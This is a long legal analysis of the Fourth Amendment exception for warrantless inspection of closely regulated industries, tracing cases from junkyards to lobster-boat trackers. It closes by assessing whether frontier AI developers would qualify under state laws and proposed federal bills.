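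The majority answered that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. Criminal law punishes theft and possession of stolen goods, while regulation sets rules for how a legitimate dismantler does business and lets officials check that the rules are followed. Inspecting the stock helped the state trace vehicles and keep thieves out of the trade, even when there were no records to compare it with. Otherwise, dismantlers who kept no records could escape the full inspection faced by those who did. The Court declined to rule on the wheelchair and walker because New York's highest court had not considered them.

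Brennan did not accept that a dismantler could escape this way. Failing to register was a felony and failing to produce the book was a misdemeanour, so Burger's answers may have given the officers grounds for an ordinary criminal warrant. Some of the officers could have stayed at the yard while the others went to a judge.

He narrowed his objection, though, by conceding that if Burger had been registered, the state could have revoked his registration for possessing stolen parts, and looking for them would then have had a regulatory purpose. O'Connor did not join this part of the dissent, which left it with two votes.

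The majority also did not object to the inspectors being police officers with the power to arrest. It noted that many states cannot afford a specialised agency for every regulatory scheme, and that a city policeman had taken part in the search of the pawnbroker's gun storeroom. The Court held that finding evidence of other crimes does not make an otherwise proper inspection unlawful.

### New York's own constitution

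The Fourth Amendment sets a minimum, and a state court may read its state's constitution to give people more protection. New York's highest court did this in two cases on April 2, 1992, both by 4 votes to 3.

In one of them, *People v Scott* (Hancock, 1992), a man tracking a wounded deer found evidence of a marijuana crop on 165 acres of rural property, which the owner had surrounded with "No Trespassing" signs. He told the state police, and an investigator later entered the land with him without a warrant. Under federal law, the Fourth Amendment does not protect open fields, even fenced ones. The New York court rejected that rule for its own state and held that people who fence or post their land can reasonably expect officials to stay out.

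The other case, *People v. Keta*, brought the junkyard law itself back before the court. In February 1988 a team from the same police division visited George Keta's dismantling business in Queens. Unlike Burger, Keta had a licence. The officers picked parts at random, checked their numbers on a computer in their patrol car, and found that two came from stolen cars. They then asked for the police book, which had no entries for those parts. A later search with a warrant found about 35 more.

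Judge Titone's majority opinion closely follows Brennan's dissent. It held that registering, paying a fee and keeping records do not make a business closely regulated. To qualify, a business would have to be subject to detailed standards on matters such as its operation and the condition of its premises. The law also failed to limit the number of searches or to guide officers in choosing which yards to search.

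The court gave much less weight to the first two federal conditions. It reasoned that the government's interest in fighting crime is always substantial and surprise inspections are always useful, so those conditions alone would leave people with almost no protection. It compared the junkyard law to the writs of assistance, general warrants that let colonial officials search any home or business for smuggled goods.

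The court also repeated its view from 1986 that the searches were solely for evidence of crime. That view fits Keta's case less well than Burger's, because Keta was licensed and the missing entries broke the record-keeping rule. But the officers checked the parts against police records before they asked to see the book, and one would expect an audit to start with the book.

The legislature could still have inspectors visit junkyards, but only under a comprehensive administrative programme unrelated to criminal enforcement. It would have to require an administrative warrant or write rules certain and regular enough to replace one. Prosecutors could still act on crimes that inspectors came across. New York has in effect kept the third federal condition and made it stricter.

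Judge Bellacosa, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the state and federal constitutions ban unreasonable searches in identical words, and that nothing about New York justified special protection for car dismantlers. Car theft there had risen by 65.4 per cent between 1986 and 1990. He also objected that the outcome now depended on who made the search. If the deer hunter had called the FBI instead of local police, a federal court could have convicted the marijuana grower.

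That complaint fairly describes how state constitutional limits work. *Keta* constrains New York's inspectors but not federal ones. A New York law on inspecting AI developers would therefore have to satisfy both *Keta* and the federal test, while a law Congress passed for federal inspectors would have to satisfy only the federal test. Courts in other states may follow *Keta* or not.

### Objections to the test

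Early critics expected courts to apply the junkyard decision more widely. *Junking Fourth Amendment*, a comment on this and another 1987 ruling, described the two as further expanding the exception and correspondingly reducing privacy.

*Disentangling Administrative Searches* (Primus, 2011) argues that the Supreme Court went wrong by merging two kinds of search that need different safeguards. In what Primus calls a dragnet, officials search everyone in a category, such as every home in a neighbourhood or every business in an industry. They have no individual suspect, so the protection has to come in advance, from a warrant or a statute that leaves them little choice about whom to search. Other searches single out a person from a group that the Court thinks has less privacy, such as school pupils, probationers or government employees. These require some discretion from the official, so the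 protection comes afterwards, when a court asks what made that person suspicious.

In 1985 the Court upheld a search of a pupil's purse, and Blackmun proposed in a separate opinion that judges could relax the usual rules where the government had "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement. Two years later he used this idea in the junkyard case. According to Primus, applying one test to both kinds of search weakened the safeguards of each. Burger's case fits her description because the police had no rule for choosing his yard and did not have to give a reason for suspecting him.

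It is less clear that the confusion caused the result. Blackmun mentions special needs only briefly and draws his three conditions from the liquor, gun and mine cases. The Court had upheld the gun statute, which allowed inspections at all reasonable times, well before the pupil's case, and Primus acknowledges that the gun decision is probably the weakest early example of the Court insisting on limits to discretion. Her distinction is still useful. A yearly visit to every large AI developer would be a dragnet, so developers would have to be protected by the schedule. If inspectors visited one developer after an employee's tip, they would need to explain why the tip was credible.

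The junkyard case is also awkward because the police carried out the inspection. Slobogin (2011) notes in *The Implications of Disentanglement* that scholars had long used the term "administrative search" for searches by officials other than the police. *Policing as Administration* proposes treating the police like any other agency. They would have to publish a draft rule and take public comments, or use a similar democratic process, before running an inspection programme aimed at a largely innocent group. Under this proposal, the Auto Crimes Division would have had to explain publicly how it chose which junkyards to visit.

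Hans (2018) objects that the historical reasons for allowing regulatory searches are too general for an era in which inspectors collect data. The officers in *Burger* copied numbers off car parts, but an inspector who copies a company's files may take information about thousands of its customers. As Hans describes current law, only the company has the right to object.

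## City of Los Angeles v. Patel and the industries courts have accepted since

The U.S. Supreme Court has not added an industry to the exception since the junkyard case of 1987, though lower courts have continued to do so. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned police access to hotels' records of their guests' names and movements. The Court ruled against the city, and judges have since disagreed about how much the decision changed the law.

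### The guest register

Los Angeles required every hotel and motel to record each guest's name, address, car, arrival and departure, room, rate and method of payment. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours had to show photo identification. The hotel had to keep these records at or near the reception desk for 90 days and show them to any Los Angeles police officer who asked. Refusing was a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Under the ordinance, officers had to avoid disrupting the business "whenever possible", but could otherwise choose when to inspect the records.

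A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, objecting to handing over their registers on demand but not to keeping them. They brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written, and offered no evidence about any particular inspection. The trial judge ruled for the city, holding that hotels had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed at first, then reversed itself after rehearing the case with more judges. It reasoned that the register was the hotel's property and that the hotel could keep others from reading it.

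The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that ruling by 5 votes to 4, in an opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. It first held that this kind of facial challenge was allowed. The city had argued that a court may strike down a law as written only if the law is unconstitutional in every application, and that police could always lawfully read a register in an emergency, with the owner's consent or with a warrant. The Court replied that police could do so in those situations without any ordinance, so they were not applications of this one. A court should consider only the searches that the law authorises. A business can therefore challenge an inspection statute as written, without arguing about how one inspector behaved.

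### A chance to object

The main holding, which does not concern closely regulated industries, is that officials making an administrative search must give the owner a chance to obtain precompliance review, unless the owner consents or there is an emergency or similar exception. The Court held this even while assuming that the inspections served a regulatory purpose, although the motel operators said the real purpose was to investigate crime. Los Angeles gave hotels no chance to obtain review. Police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing an inspection, even if they had searched the hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing.

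The U.S. Supreme Court described a remedy that would place little burden on the police. An officer could fill in an administrative subpoena at the reception desk, without probable cause, and the Court expected most owners to comply. An owner who suspected harassment could ask an administrative law judge to cancel the subpoena, and an officer who reasonably feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. The Court cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 such subpoena powers across the federal executive branch.

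Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a commentary on the ruling, describes a greater loss to the police. The ordinance was supposed to deter crime by letting hotels, and presumably their guests, know that an officer could check the register at any time without a special reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), city attorney Mike Feuer called the ruling narrow and expected to write a new ordinance that complied with it. The two descriptions are compatible. The police could still get the registers, even by surprise if they obtained a warrant *ex parte*, but they could no longer punish an owner for asking someone else to review the demand first.

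### Why hotels did not qualify

Owners in closely regulated industries have no general right to precompliance review, so the city also argued that hotels belonged in that category. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, noting that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It said hotels differed from those four because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

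That phrase has caused a good deal of litigation because it could either describe the four old cases or set a new condition for adding industries to them. It also fits poorly with the junkyard case, where the danger was that junkyards gave car thieves a market. Los Angeles was worried about drug dealing, prostitution and human trafficking in motels. If the crimes that a business attracts count as a risk, motels seem to pose a greater one than junkyards, and if they don't count, it is hard to see why junkyards qualified.

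The Court's other, clearer reason was that most of the rules for Los Angeles hotels also applied to many other businesses. Hotels needed a licence, collected taxes, posted their rates and met sanitary standards. If rules like these were enough, the exception would displace the general requirement for a warrant. This reasoning comes close to Justice William Brennan's dissent in the junkyard case. A government now has to show that its rules set the industry apart.

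The city also claimed a centuries-old tradition of warrantless hotel searches. The Court accepted that history was relevant but thought the evidence mostly showed that the law had long required inns to take in travellers, which is different from requiring them to allow searches.

The Court added that the ordinance would fail the three-part *Burger* test even if hotels were closely regulated. The city had argued that warrantless inspections were necessary because an owner with time to object would falsify the register. The Court replied that a government could say this about any record-keeping rule, and that an *ex parte* warrant or an officer guarding the register would prevent falsification. The ordinance also failed the requirement of certainty and regularity because it did not specify which hotels officers should inspect or in what circumstances.

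The Court had upheld the New York junkyard law even though it had the same gaps. *Patel* did not overrule that decision, so a lawyer can use the two cases to argue for either a lenient or a strict reading of the test. Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, on the day of the *Patel* ruling, that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries. A careful legislature would draft a law that meets the strict reading.

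### The dissents

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, stressed that the ordinance let police inspect only the guest register and gave them no right to enter any private part of the motel. The city wanted to deter criminals from using motels by making guests identify themselves. This would work only if motels kept their registers, so the city used spot checks to make sure they did. Scalia gave examples of what motels could conceal, including smugglers holding migrants there for ransom.

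Scalia thought it proved nothing that the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries, since the Court chooses which cases it hears. Lower courts have to decide the appeals that reach them, and they had already accepted pharmacies, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers as closely regulated. Few of these are dangerous. In his view, the exception depended on what people entering a trade could expect, and danger had never been the reason for it. On the history of inns, he noted that Massachusetts law in 1788 let local officials search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant.

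Scalia also accused the majority of turning "necessary" into a requirement to use the least restrictive means. This is a fair complaint about the majority's fallback reasoning, because almost any agency, including the police who inspected New York's junkyards, could seek a warrant *ex parte*.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas, wrote separately. Courthouse News, a legal news service, reported that he too had doubts about the majority's approach to administrative searches and closely regulated industries, but his main objection was that the Court should not have struck the provision down as written. Alito saw nothing unconstitutional about using the ordinance to punish an owner who hides a register when the police have a valid search warrant for it. The majority answered that California already had a separate law against obstructing officers, and that a penalty's usefulness in other cases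 cannot save a statute that authorizes unlawful searches.

### Does the industry have to be dangerous?

Businesses challenging inspections soon argued that *Patel* had limited the exception to intrinsically dangerous industries. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2023) reviewed how the federal appeals courts, known as circuits, had responded. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in a 2016 trucking case, and the Sixth Circuit rejected it in a 2018 case about precious metals dealers in Ohio. Both treated danger as one factor among several. In 2019, the Eighth Circuit seemed to make danger a requirement, but only in passing.

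Elrod's own court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed with the Sixth and Seventh Circuits. No one had given it a reason in the Fourth Amendment's text or history to distinguish dangerous industries from others. The Fifth Circuit read the sentence in *Patel* as an observation about the industries the Supreme Court had already accepted as closely regulated.

The disagreement matters most to trades that cause little harm but have long been under official supervision. Such a trade can still qualify as closely regulated under the Sixth Circuit's approach, but apparently not under the Eighth Circuit's. The disagreement matters little to a plainly dangerous business, because no circuit treats danger as sufficient without regulation.

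### Massage parlours, doctors and film producers

The Ninth Circuit struck down the Los Angeles hotel ordinance before the Supreme Court did. Six years after *Patel*, in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), it upheld warrantless inspections of massage businesses in the same county. City authorities had searched a massage business without a warrant, and its owner sued. In an opinion by Judge Owens, the panel held that massage is a closely regulated industry in California and dismissed the suit.

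Stevenson (2022), in *Kilgore v. City of South El Monte*, summarises how the searches met the *Burger* conditions. Curbing prostitution and human trafficking was a substantial interest, a massage business could easily conceal violations if inspectors needed a warrant, and the inspection programme was certain and regular enough. Los Angeles had cited much the same public interest in defending its hotel ordinance, and also feared that owners would conceal violations. But massage, unlike the hotel business, had a long history of regulation aimed at that trade.

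Billings, Montana, passed a licensing ordinance for massage therapists that also allowed inspections. Therapists challenged it, and their lawyer told the court that the city was claiming the power to search "every room, cabinet and storage area" as often as its officers liked (Merrill, *Massage therapists challenge Montana anti-trafficking ordinance*). In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that massage was closely regulated in Montana too, because its regulation there had been pervasive and long-lasting.

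The therapists also argued that the ordinance's real purpose was to fight crime. The court disagreed, finding that Billings was using licences and inspections to discourage illicit businesses, much as New York had done with its junkyards. Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit bars Montana city from inspecting home-based massage therapists* (2025) reports that officials may inspect commercial premises but may not search the homes of therapists who work from home. A trade's closely regulated status therefore does not permit warrantless inspection of every place where it is practised.

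The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result for doctors in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), holding that medicine as a whole was not closely regulated, even though doctors have more rules to follow than massage therapists and a bad doctor can do more damage. Texas Medical Board investigators had arrived at a doctor's office with a subpoena demanding patient records immediately. The court found that this gave the doctor no real chance at precompliance review, and that the board could not rely on the exception for closely regulated industries. It also held that the investigators could not be made to pay damages, because the law had been unclear.

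Elrod lists the factors the Fifth Circuit used in that case:

1. the history of warrantless searches in the industry;
2. how extensive the regulatory scheme is;
3. whether other states have similar schemes;
4. whether the industry would threaten public welfare if nobody regulated it.

Medicine clearly does well on the second and fourth factors but is weak on the first. Officials have not traditionally walked into doctors' offices to read the files, and patients have long expected them not to. The court left open the possibility that a narrower group, such as doctors who prescribe controlled drugs, might qualify.

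Federal law requires producers of sexually explicit material to keep proof that their performers are adults, and it allowed officials to inspect that proof without a warrant. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), the Third Circuit relied on *Patel* to hold that the producers were not a closely regulated industry and that the government had not shown that warrantless inspections were necessary. Few government interests are stronger than keeping children out of such films, so the ruling also shows that a strong interest is not enough on its own to justify warrantless inspection.

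| Business | Appeals court and year | Closely regulated? | What counted for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial trucking | Seventh Circuit, 2016 | Yes | Detailed federal rules on drivers and vehicles |
| Producers of sexually explicit material | Third Circuit, 2016 | No | Little regulation of the trade beyond record-keeping |
| Precious metals dealers in Ohio | Sixth Circuit, 2018 | Yes | State licensing and record-keeping rules for the trade |
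| Medicine as a whole | Fifth Circuit, 2019 | No | Heavy regulation, but no tradition of warrantless searches |
| Massage in California | Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Yes | Long regulation of the trade |
| Charter-boat fishing | Fifth Circuit, 2023 | No | No evidence of past searches or similar state schemes |
| Massage in Montana | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Yes | Long regulation of the trade; homes excluded |
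| Lobster fishing in Maine | First Circuit, 2025 | Not decided | The challenger had conceded the point |

### Drawing the boundary of an industry

The charter-boat decision depended largely on how the industry was defined. The trial judge had found that fishing was closely regulated, citing older cases about commercial fishing fleets. Elrod held that commercial fishing was the wrong industry to consider. A charter boat is 30 to 40 feet long and takes six to eight people fishing or sightseeing, and charter boats account for about 0.2 per cent of the fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law also distinguishes charter fishing from commercial fishing.

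Other circuits have drawn similar lines. Elrod cites a 2006 Tenth Circuit ruling that a man in a pickup truck was outside the exception even if commercial trucking was within it. Caution is needed because an industry defined as broadly as "transport" or "food" covers almost anyone, and the government can nearly always find old inspection laws somewhere in it.

This is in some tension with the junkyard case, where the Supreme Court counted 140 years of rules for junk shops as part of the history of regulating car dismantlers. Elrod answers that history matters only for its effect on what the owner expects. Nobody had shown that searches of commercial fishing boats ever extended to charter boats, so charter captains had no reason to expect them. Car dismantlers bought and sold second-hand goods much as junk shops had, so a dismantler could more easily see the old rules as applying to him. The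 distinction is a fine one, and another court could have drawn it differently.

The best predictor of these decisions is generally whether officials have a record of inspecting that particular trade without warrants. The next best is whether the rules govern how the trade does its work, or are the licences and health standards that many businesses face. Danger is a weaker predictor than the wording of *Patel* suggests, since medicine is riskier than massage and still fell outside the exception.

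The government's evidence also matters. The Fifth Circuit repeatedly noted that officials had brought no evidence about charter boats in particular. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived a suit by a couple who trained dogs in Kansas. Judge Thompson (2025), in *Thompson v. Wilson*, describes that ruling as requiring the state to prove that its rules could work only with warrantless inspections. A legislature that wants the exception would do well to collect such evidence before it writes the law.

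Results also vary by circuit. The Fifth Circuit has considered dozens of these cases and, by Elrod's account, has accepted only coal mining and commercial trucking as closely regulated. The Third and Ninth Circuits accepted commercial fishing in the 1980s, but Elrod was "not so sure" about it, partly because those rulings came before the junkyard decision. A company in Houston is therefore in a better position to challenge a warrantless inspection than a similar one in San Francisco.

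### Logging devices in trucks

Inspectors used to visit a business, but in the monitoring cases the government requires the business to install a device that keeps recording. Judges have had to evaluate this requirement under a test they wrote for junkyards and mines.

Commercial trucking was the first industry that courts accepted as closely regulated after *Patel*. Federal rules limit how many hours truck drivers may work, and drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. The Department of Transportation began requiring commercial trucks to carry electronic devices that log the hours automatically. A group of independent drivers sued, and in 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld the requirement under *Burger*.

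The threshold question in the trucking case was fairly easy, since courts had long treated trucking as closely regulated. It was harder to decide what counted as the search. The Seventh Circuit focused on the moment when an official reads the data, but the search could also be seen as continuous, happening as the device records. In the lobster case nine years later, both sides described the search as continuous, and the First Circuit accepted that description. The choice affects how the test applies, because a device that records continuously has no particular time and place for a statute to limit, as a roadside check does.

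### Charter boats in the Gulf

The charter-boat rule was more demanding. A 2020 Department of Commerce regulation required each boat to carry a device that sent its position to the government at least once an hour, day and night, even when the captain was using the boat for a family outing. There were limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water. The device cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month in fees, for businesses that netted roughly $26,000 a year.

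A trial judge upheld the rule, and a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation called the opinion "quite sound". The Fifth Circuit reversed in February 2023, mainly on the ground that the fisheries statute did not authorise the rule. Congress had allowed regulators to require equipment that helped enforce the statute, but captains already had to report where they were going, how long they would be out and what they caught. At oral argument, the government's lawyer could not name a single inaccurate report. The tracker showed where a boat was, and Elrod could not see how this helped enforce any of the statute's requirements.

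The court's second reason was that, even if the statute were ambiguous, judges should avoid reading it in a way that raises serious constitutional problems. As part of this reasoning, the court concluded that charter fishing is not closely regulated. Because the exception did not apply, the court had to consider whether captains could reasonably expect privacy in their movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a criminal case about location records from a mobile phone, the Supreme Court had said that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements. The Fifth Circuit therefore had "serious concerns" about the tracking rule, but expressly did not decide whether it violated the Fourth Amendment. Chief Judge Priscilla Richman, one of the three judges, did not join the constitutional discussion.

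The agency also made a procedural error. At least three people had submitted an identical comment saying that the tracking would violate their Fourth Amendment rights. The agency treated this as a worry about confidential business data and promised to keep the data secret. The court held that the agency had misunderstood the comment, since a promise to keep location data secret does not answer an objection to collecting it. Agencies that create inspection programmes by regulation have to address that objection openly.

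### Lobster boats in Maine

Maine imposed an even stricter rule in September 2023, when it began requiring its federally licensed lobster boats to carry trackers that record their position once a minute. The trackers must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even at the dock or on a personal trip. The rule carried out a plan by a commission of Atlantic states, mainly to keep North Atlantic right whales from getting caught in fishing lines. The states also wanted better information about lobster stocks and easier enforcement offshore.

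Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued with several others and lost in the trial court. The First Circuit affirmed on November 18, 2025. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search. The lobstermen had conceded that lobster fishing was closely regulated and that the state had a substantial interest in managing it. On appeal, Thompson tried to withdraw the concession that the industry was closely regulated, but the court would not let him.

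He then argued that a search that passes the *Burger* test must also be generally reasonable, and that constant tracking is not. Judge Thompson rejected this because courts use the test to decide whether such a search is reasonable. Its three conditions already take account of the owner's privacy, so courts do not balance the interests again.

On necessity, the lobsterman relied on Scalia's description of the majority's approach in *Patel* to argue that, since 2015, the law has required the state to use the least intrusive method that works. Maine could, for example, track boats only in federal waters or record their position less often. The First Circuit replied that the test in *Patel* is whether the government needs to search without a warrant, not whether it chose the least intrusive kind of warrantless search, and that the Supreme Court had not considered whether Los Angeles police could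 have asked for registers by email.

This reading fits *Patel*, where the alternatives the Court discussed were warrants, subpoenas and guarding the hotel registry until a hearing. But it protects owners less than the word "necessary" implies. Once a state shows that it needs some form of warrantless search, the method it chooses only has to reasonably advance its purpose. Any further limit has to come from the third condition.

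On that condition, the tracker had an advantage over a human inspector because it recorded every licensed boat in the same way, so no official could single out a captain he disliked. It also sent only time and position, and gave nobody the right to board the boat. The difficulty was that the search never stopped while the boat was afloat. Judge Thompson compared lobster boats with trucks, which run at all hours, and reasoned that lawbreakers would go out at night if inspections were allowed only by day.

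The comparison works less well for a lobsterman's personal trips than for hauling traps at 3 a.m. Even if choosing a regulated trade means accepting its inspections, it is hard to see why that acceptance would cover a Sunday outing with no traps aboard. The court answered that letting captains turn their trackers on and off could distort the data. That is a practical reason to track personal trips, but it does not show that captains gave up their privacy on those trips.

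When the lobsterman asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, joined a small-business association in supporting him. It warned in *Thompson v. Wilson* that courts had already accepted a vast number of industries as closely regulated, and that agencies could now impose constant tracking on any of them. This overstates the decision, since any other tracking requirement would still have to pass the *Burger* test for its industry. But the concern is reasonable, because the First Circuit's reading of necessity would let other agencies choose tracking over visits without showing that visits had failed.

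Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) highlighted the concessions and argued that the ruling was consistent with the Supreme Court's precedents. The Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that the state can now track about 1,200 licence holders, according to the foundation that represented the lobsterman. The Court did not decide whether the lower court was right, so other circuits remain free to disagree.

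The First Circuit thought *Carpenter* had little bearing on Maine's rule because *Carpenter* concerned a criminal investigation, while the Fifth Circuit took it seriously in a dispute about fishing regulation. But the two courts were answering slightly different questions. The Fifth Circuit had found that its industry fell outside the exception for closely regulated industries, whereas the lobstermen in the First Circuit had conceded that theirs fell within it. Judge Thompson wrote in a footnote that the First Circuit was not deciding whether *Patel* had changed the standard for calling an industry closely regulated. A lobsterman who sues later can contest whether the industry meets that standard.

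## Whether frontier AI development is closely regulated

Frontier AI developers face more rules at the end of 2026 than two years earlier, but few of those rules govern how they build models. The main state laws require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Congress has not passed a law that licenses developers or sets safety standards for their work. Today, a court would probably find that frontier AI development is not closely regulated, although the right federal statute could change that.

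### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce the risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

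The words "comply with" make a company's published promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. A mine inspector checks every quarry against the same federal standards, while an official enforcing SB 53 would apply different rules to each developer, and the developer could revise them. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives its aim as creating "more transparency", which fairly describes the law.

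New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), bringing the law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file disclosure statements with this office and pay a share of its costs (Wikipedia, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,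 plus $1,000 a day for failing to file.

The RAISE Act in its present form requires developers to file with an agency, pay a fee and keep officials informed, which is roughly what New York required of its junkyards. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court found those requirements enough to make junkyards closely regulated, given the trade's long history, but New York's highest court did not in *Keta*. The Act would therefore almost certainly not make developers closely regulated under New York's constitution, and it would be a weak basis for that status under federal law.

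The new office could change this by writing stricter rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General will also enforce some of the duties. But another law firm, Akerman, points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

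An Illinois bill, SB 315, would fill that gap by requiring annual independent audits. Akerman reported that Governor JB Pritzker was eager to sign it. Compulsory audits would regulate the industry further, but private audits give a company little reason to expect government inspectors.

### Federal law

Federal oversight of AI development was briefly stronger than it is now. Lu (2025) recounts in *Compute Monitoring* that a 2023 executive order directed cloud companies to alert the government when foreign customers used their hardware to train models with potential malicious uses. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He later signed an order targeting state AI regulation, as the National Law Review notes, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. These changes gave developers little reason to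 expect lasting federal supervision.

The federal government also uses its older export control powers to require a licence for shipping advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and Commerce Department officials check on some foreign buyers. These controls are strict, but they don't regulate how anyone trains a model.

The other power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that helps the government direct industry for national defence. The section lets the President demand records and inspect the premises or property of "any person" where necessary to administer the Act, and wilful refusal can bring a fine or jail. Congress's 2018 extension of the section ran until September 30, 2025, so the power now depends on later renewals.

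Even if in force, section 705 would do little to show that AI development is closely regulated. It covers almost everyone, like the workplace safety law in Barlow's, so it gives AI developers no reason to expect more supervision than other businesses get. A president who used it for routine AI inspections might also have trouble persuading judges that Congress intended that use. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog points out that the Supreme Court recently refused, by 6 votes to 3, to read an emergency powers statute as authorising peacetime tariffs.

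| Law | Licence | Operating standards | Records and reports | Government inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | The developer's own framework | Framework, transparency reports, incidents | No clear mechanism for checking compliance | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | The developer's own framework | As in California, plus the disclosure statement | No clear mechanism yet | $1 million, then $3 million |
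| Chip export controls | For certain exports | Conditions on exports, none on training | Export records | Checks on some foreign buyers | Civil and criminal |
| Defense Production Act, section 705, if renewed | None | None | On demand | Premises and property of any person | Fine or jail |

### Bills that would add to the rules

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much tougher-looking bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

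The bill is severe, but it contains hardly any rules about building AI. A developer complies by taking part in the tests and supplying what the department requests. It could then release a system that did badly, because the bill sets no passing standard. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan covering standards, licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation. That may be right, but a court would judge an inspection by the rules in force at the time.

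The bill also gives officials no power to enter premises, and its demand for documents and weights is vulnerable under *Patel*. Like the Los Angeles hotel ordinance in that case, the bill gives the company no chance to seek review before a penalty, and its fines are far larger. To defend the demand, the government would have to persuade a court that AI developers are closely regulated or that the bill leaves room for review.

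LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. A broader bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes an evaluation programme under the same section headings, so the idea could still reach a vote through that bill.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Under the audits, these companies would be supervised more closely.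 But the override could suspend many of the rules they now face, and courts treat similar state schemes as evidence that an industry is closely regulated.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, reviewed a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with the evaluations. A court might well consider whether it does, since developers have little reason to expect evaluations that regularly fail to happen.

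The most demanding recent proposal came from the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators working inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access". Congress would also restrict the use of powerful models to improve their successors, and would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

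These rules would govern how developers work, which the state laws mostly avoid. Amodei would license the testers rather than the developers, but a government power to block training comes close to licensing developers. The embedded evaluators would also make it hard for a company to claim that it expected no outside scrutiny. Amodei notes that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but this does little to establish closely regulated status, which depends on the supervision that the law has led a company to expect.

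Amodei's plan also differs from the House draft on state law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could go further in most areas, so developers would have to follow federal rules as well as California's and New York's. The plan also goes well beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which had proposed that developers hire an independent evaluator and share details of their security with an agency on request.

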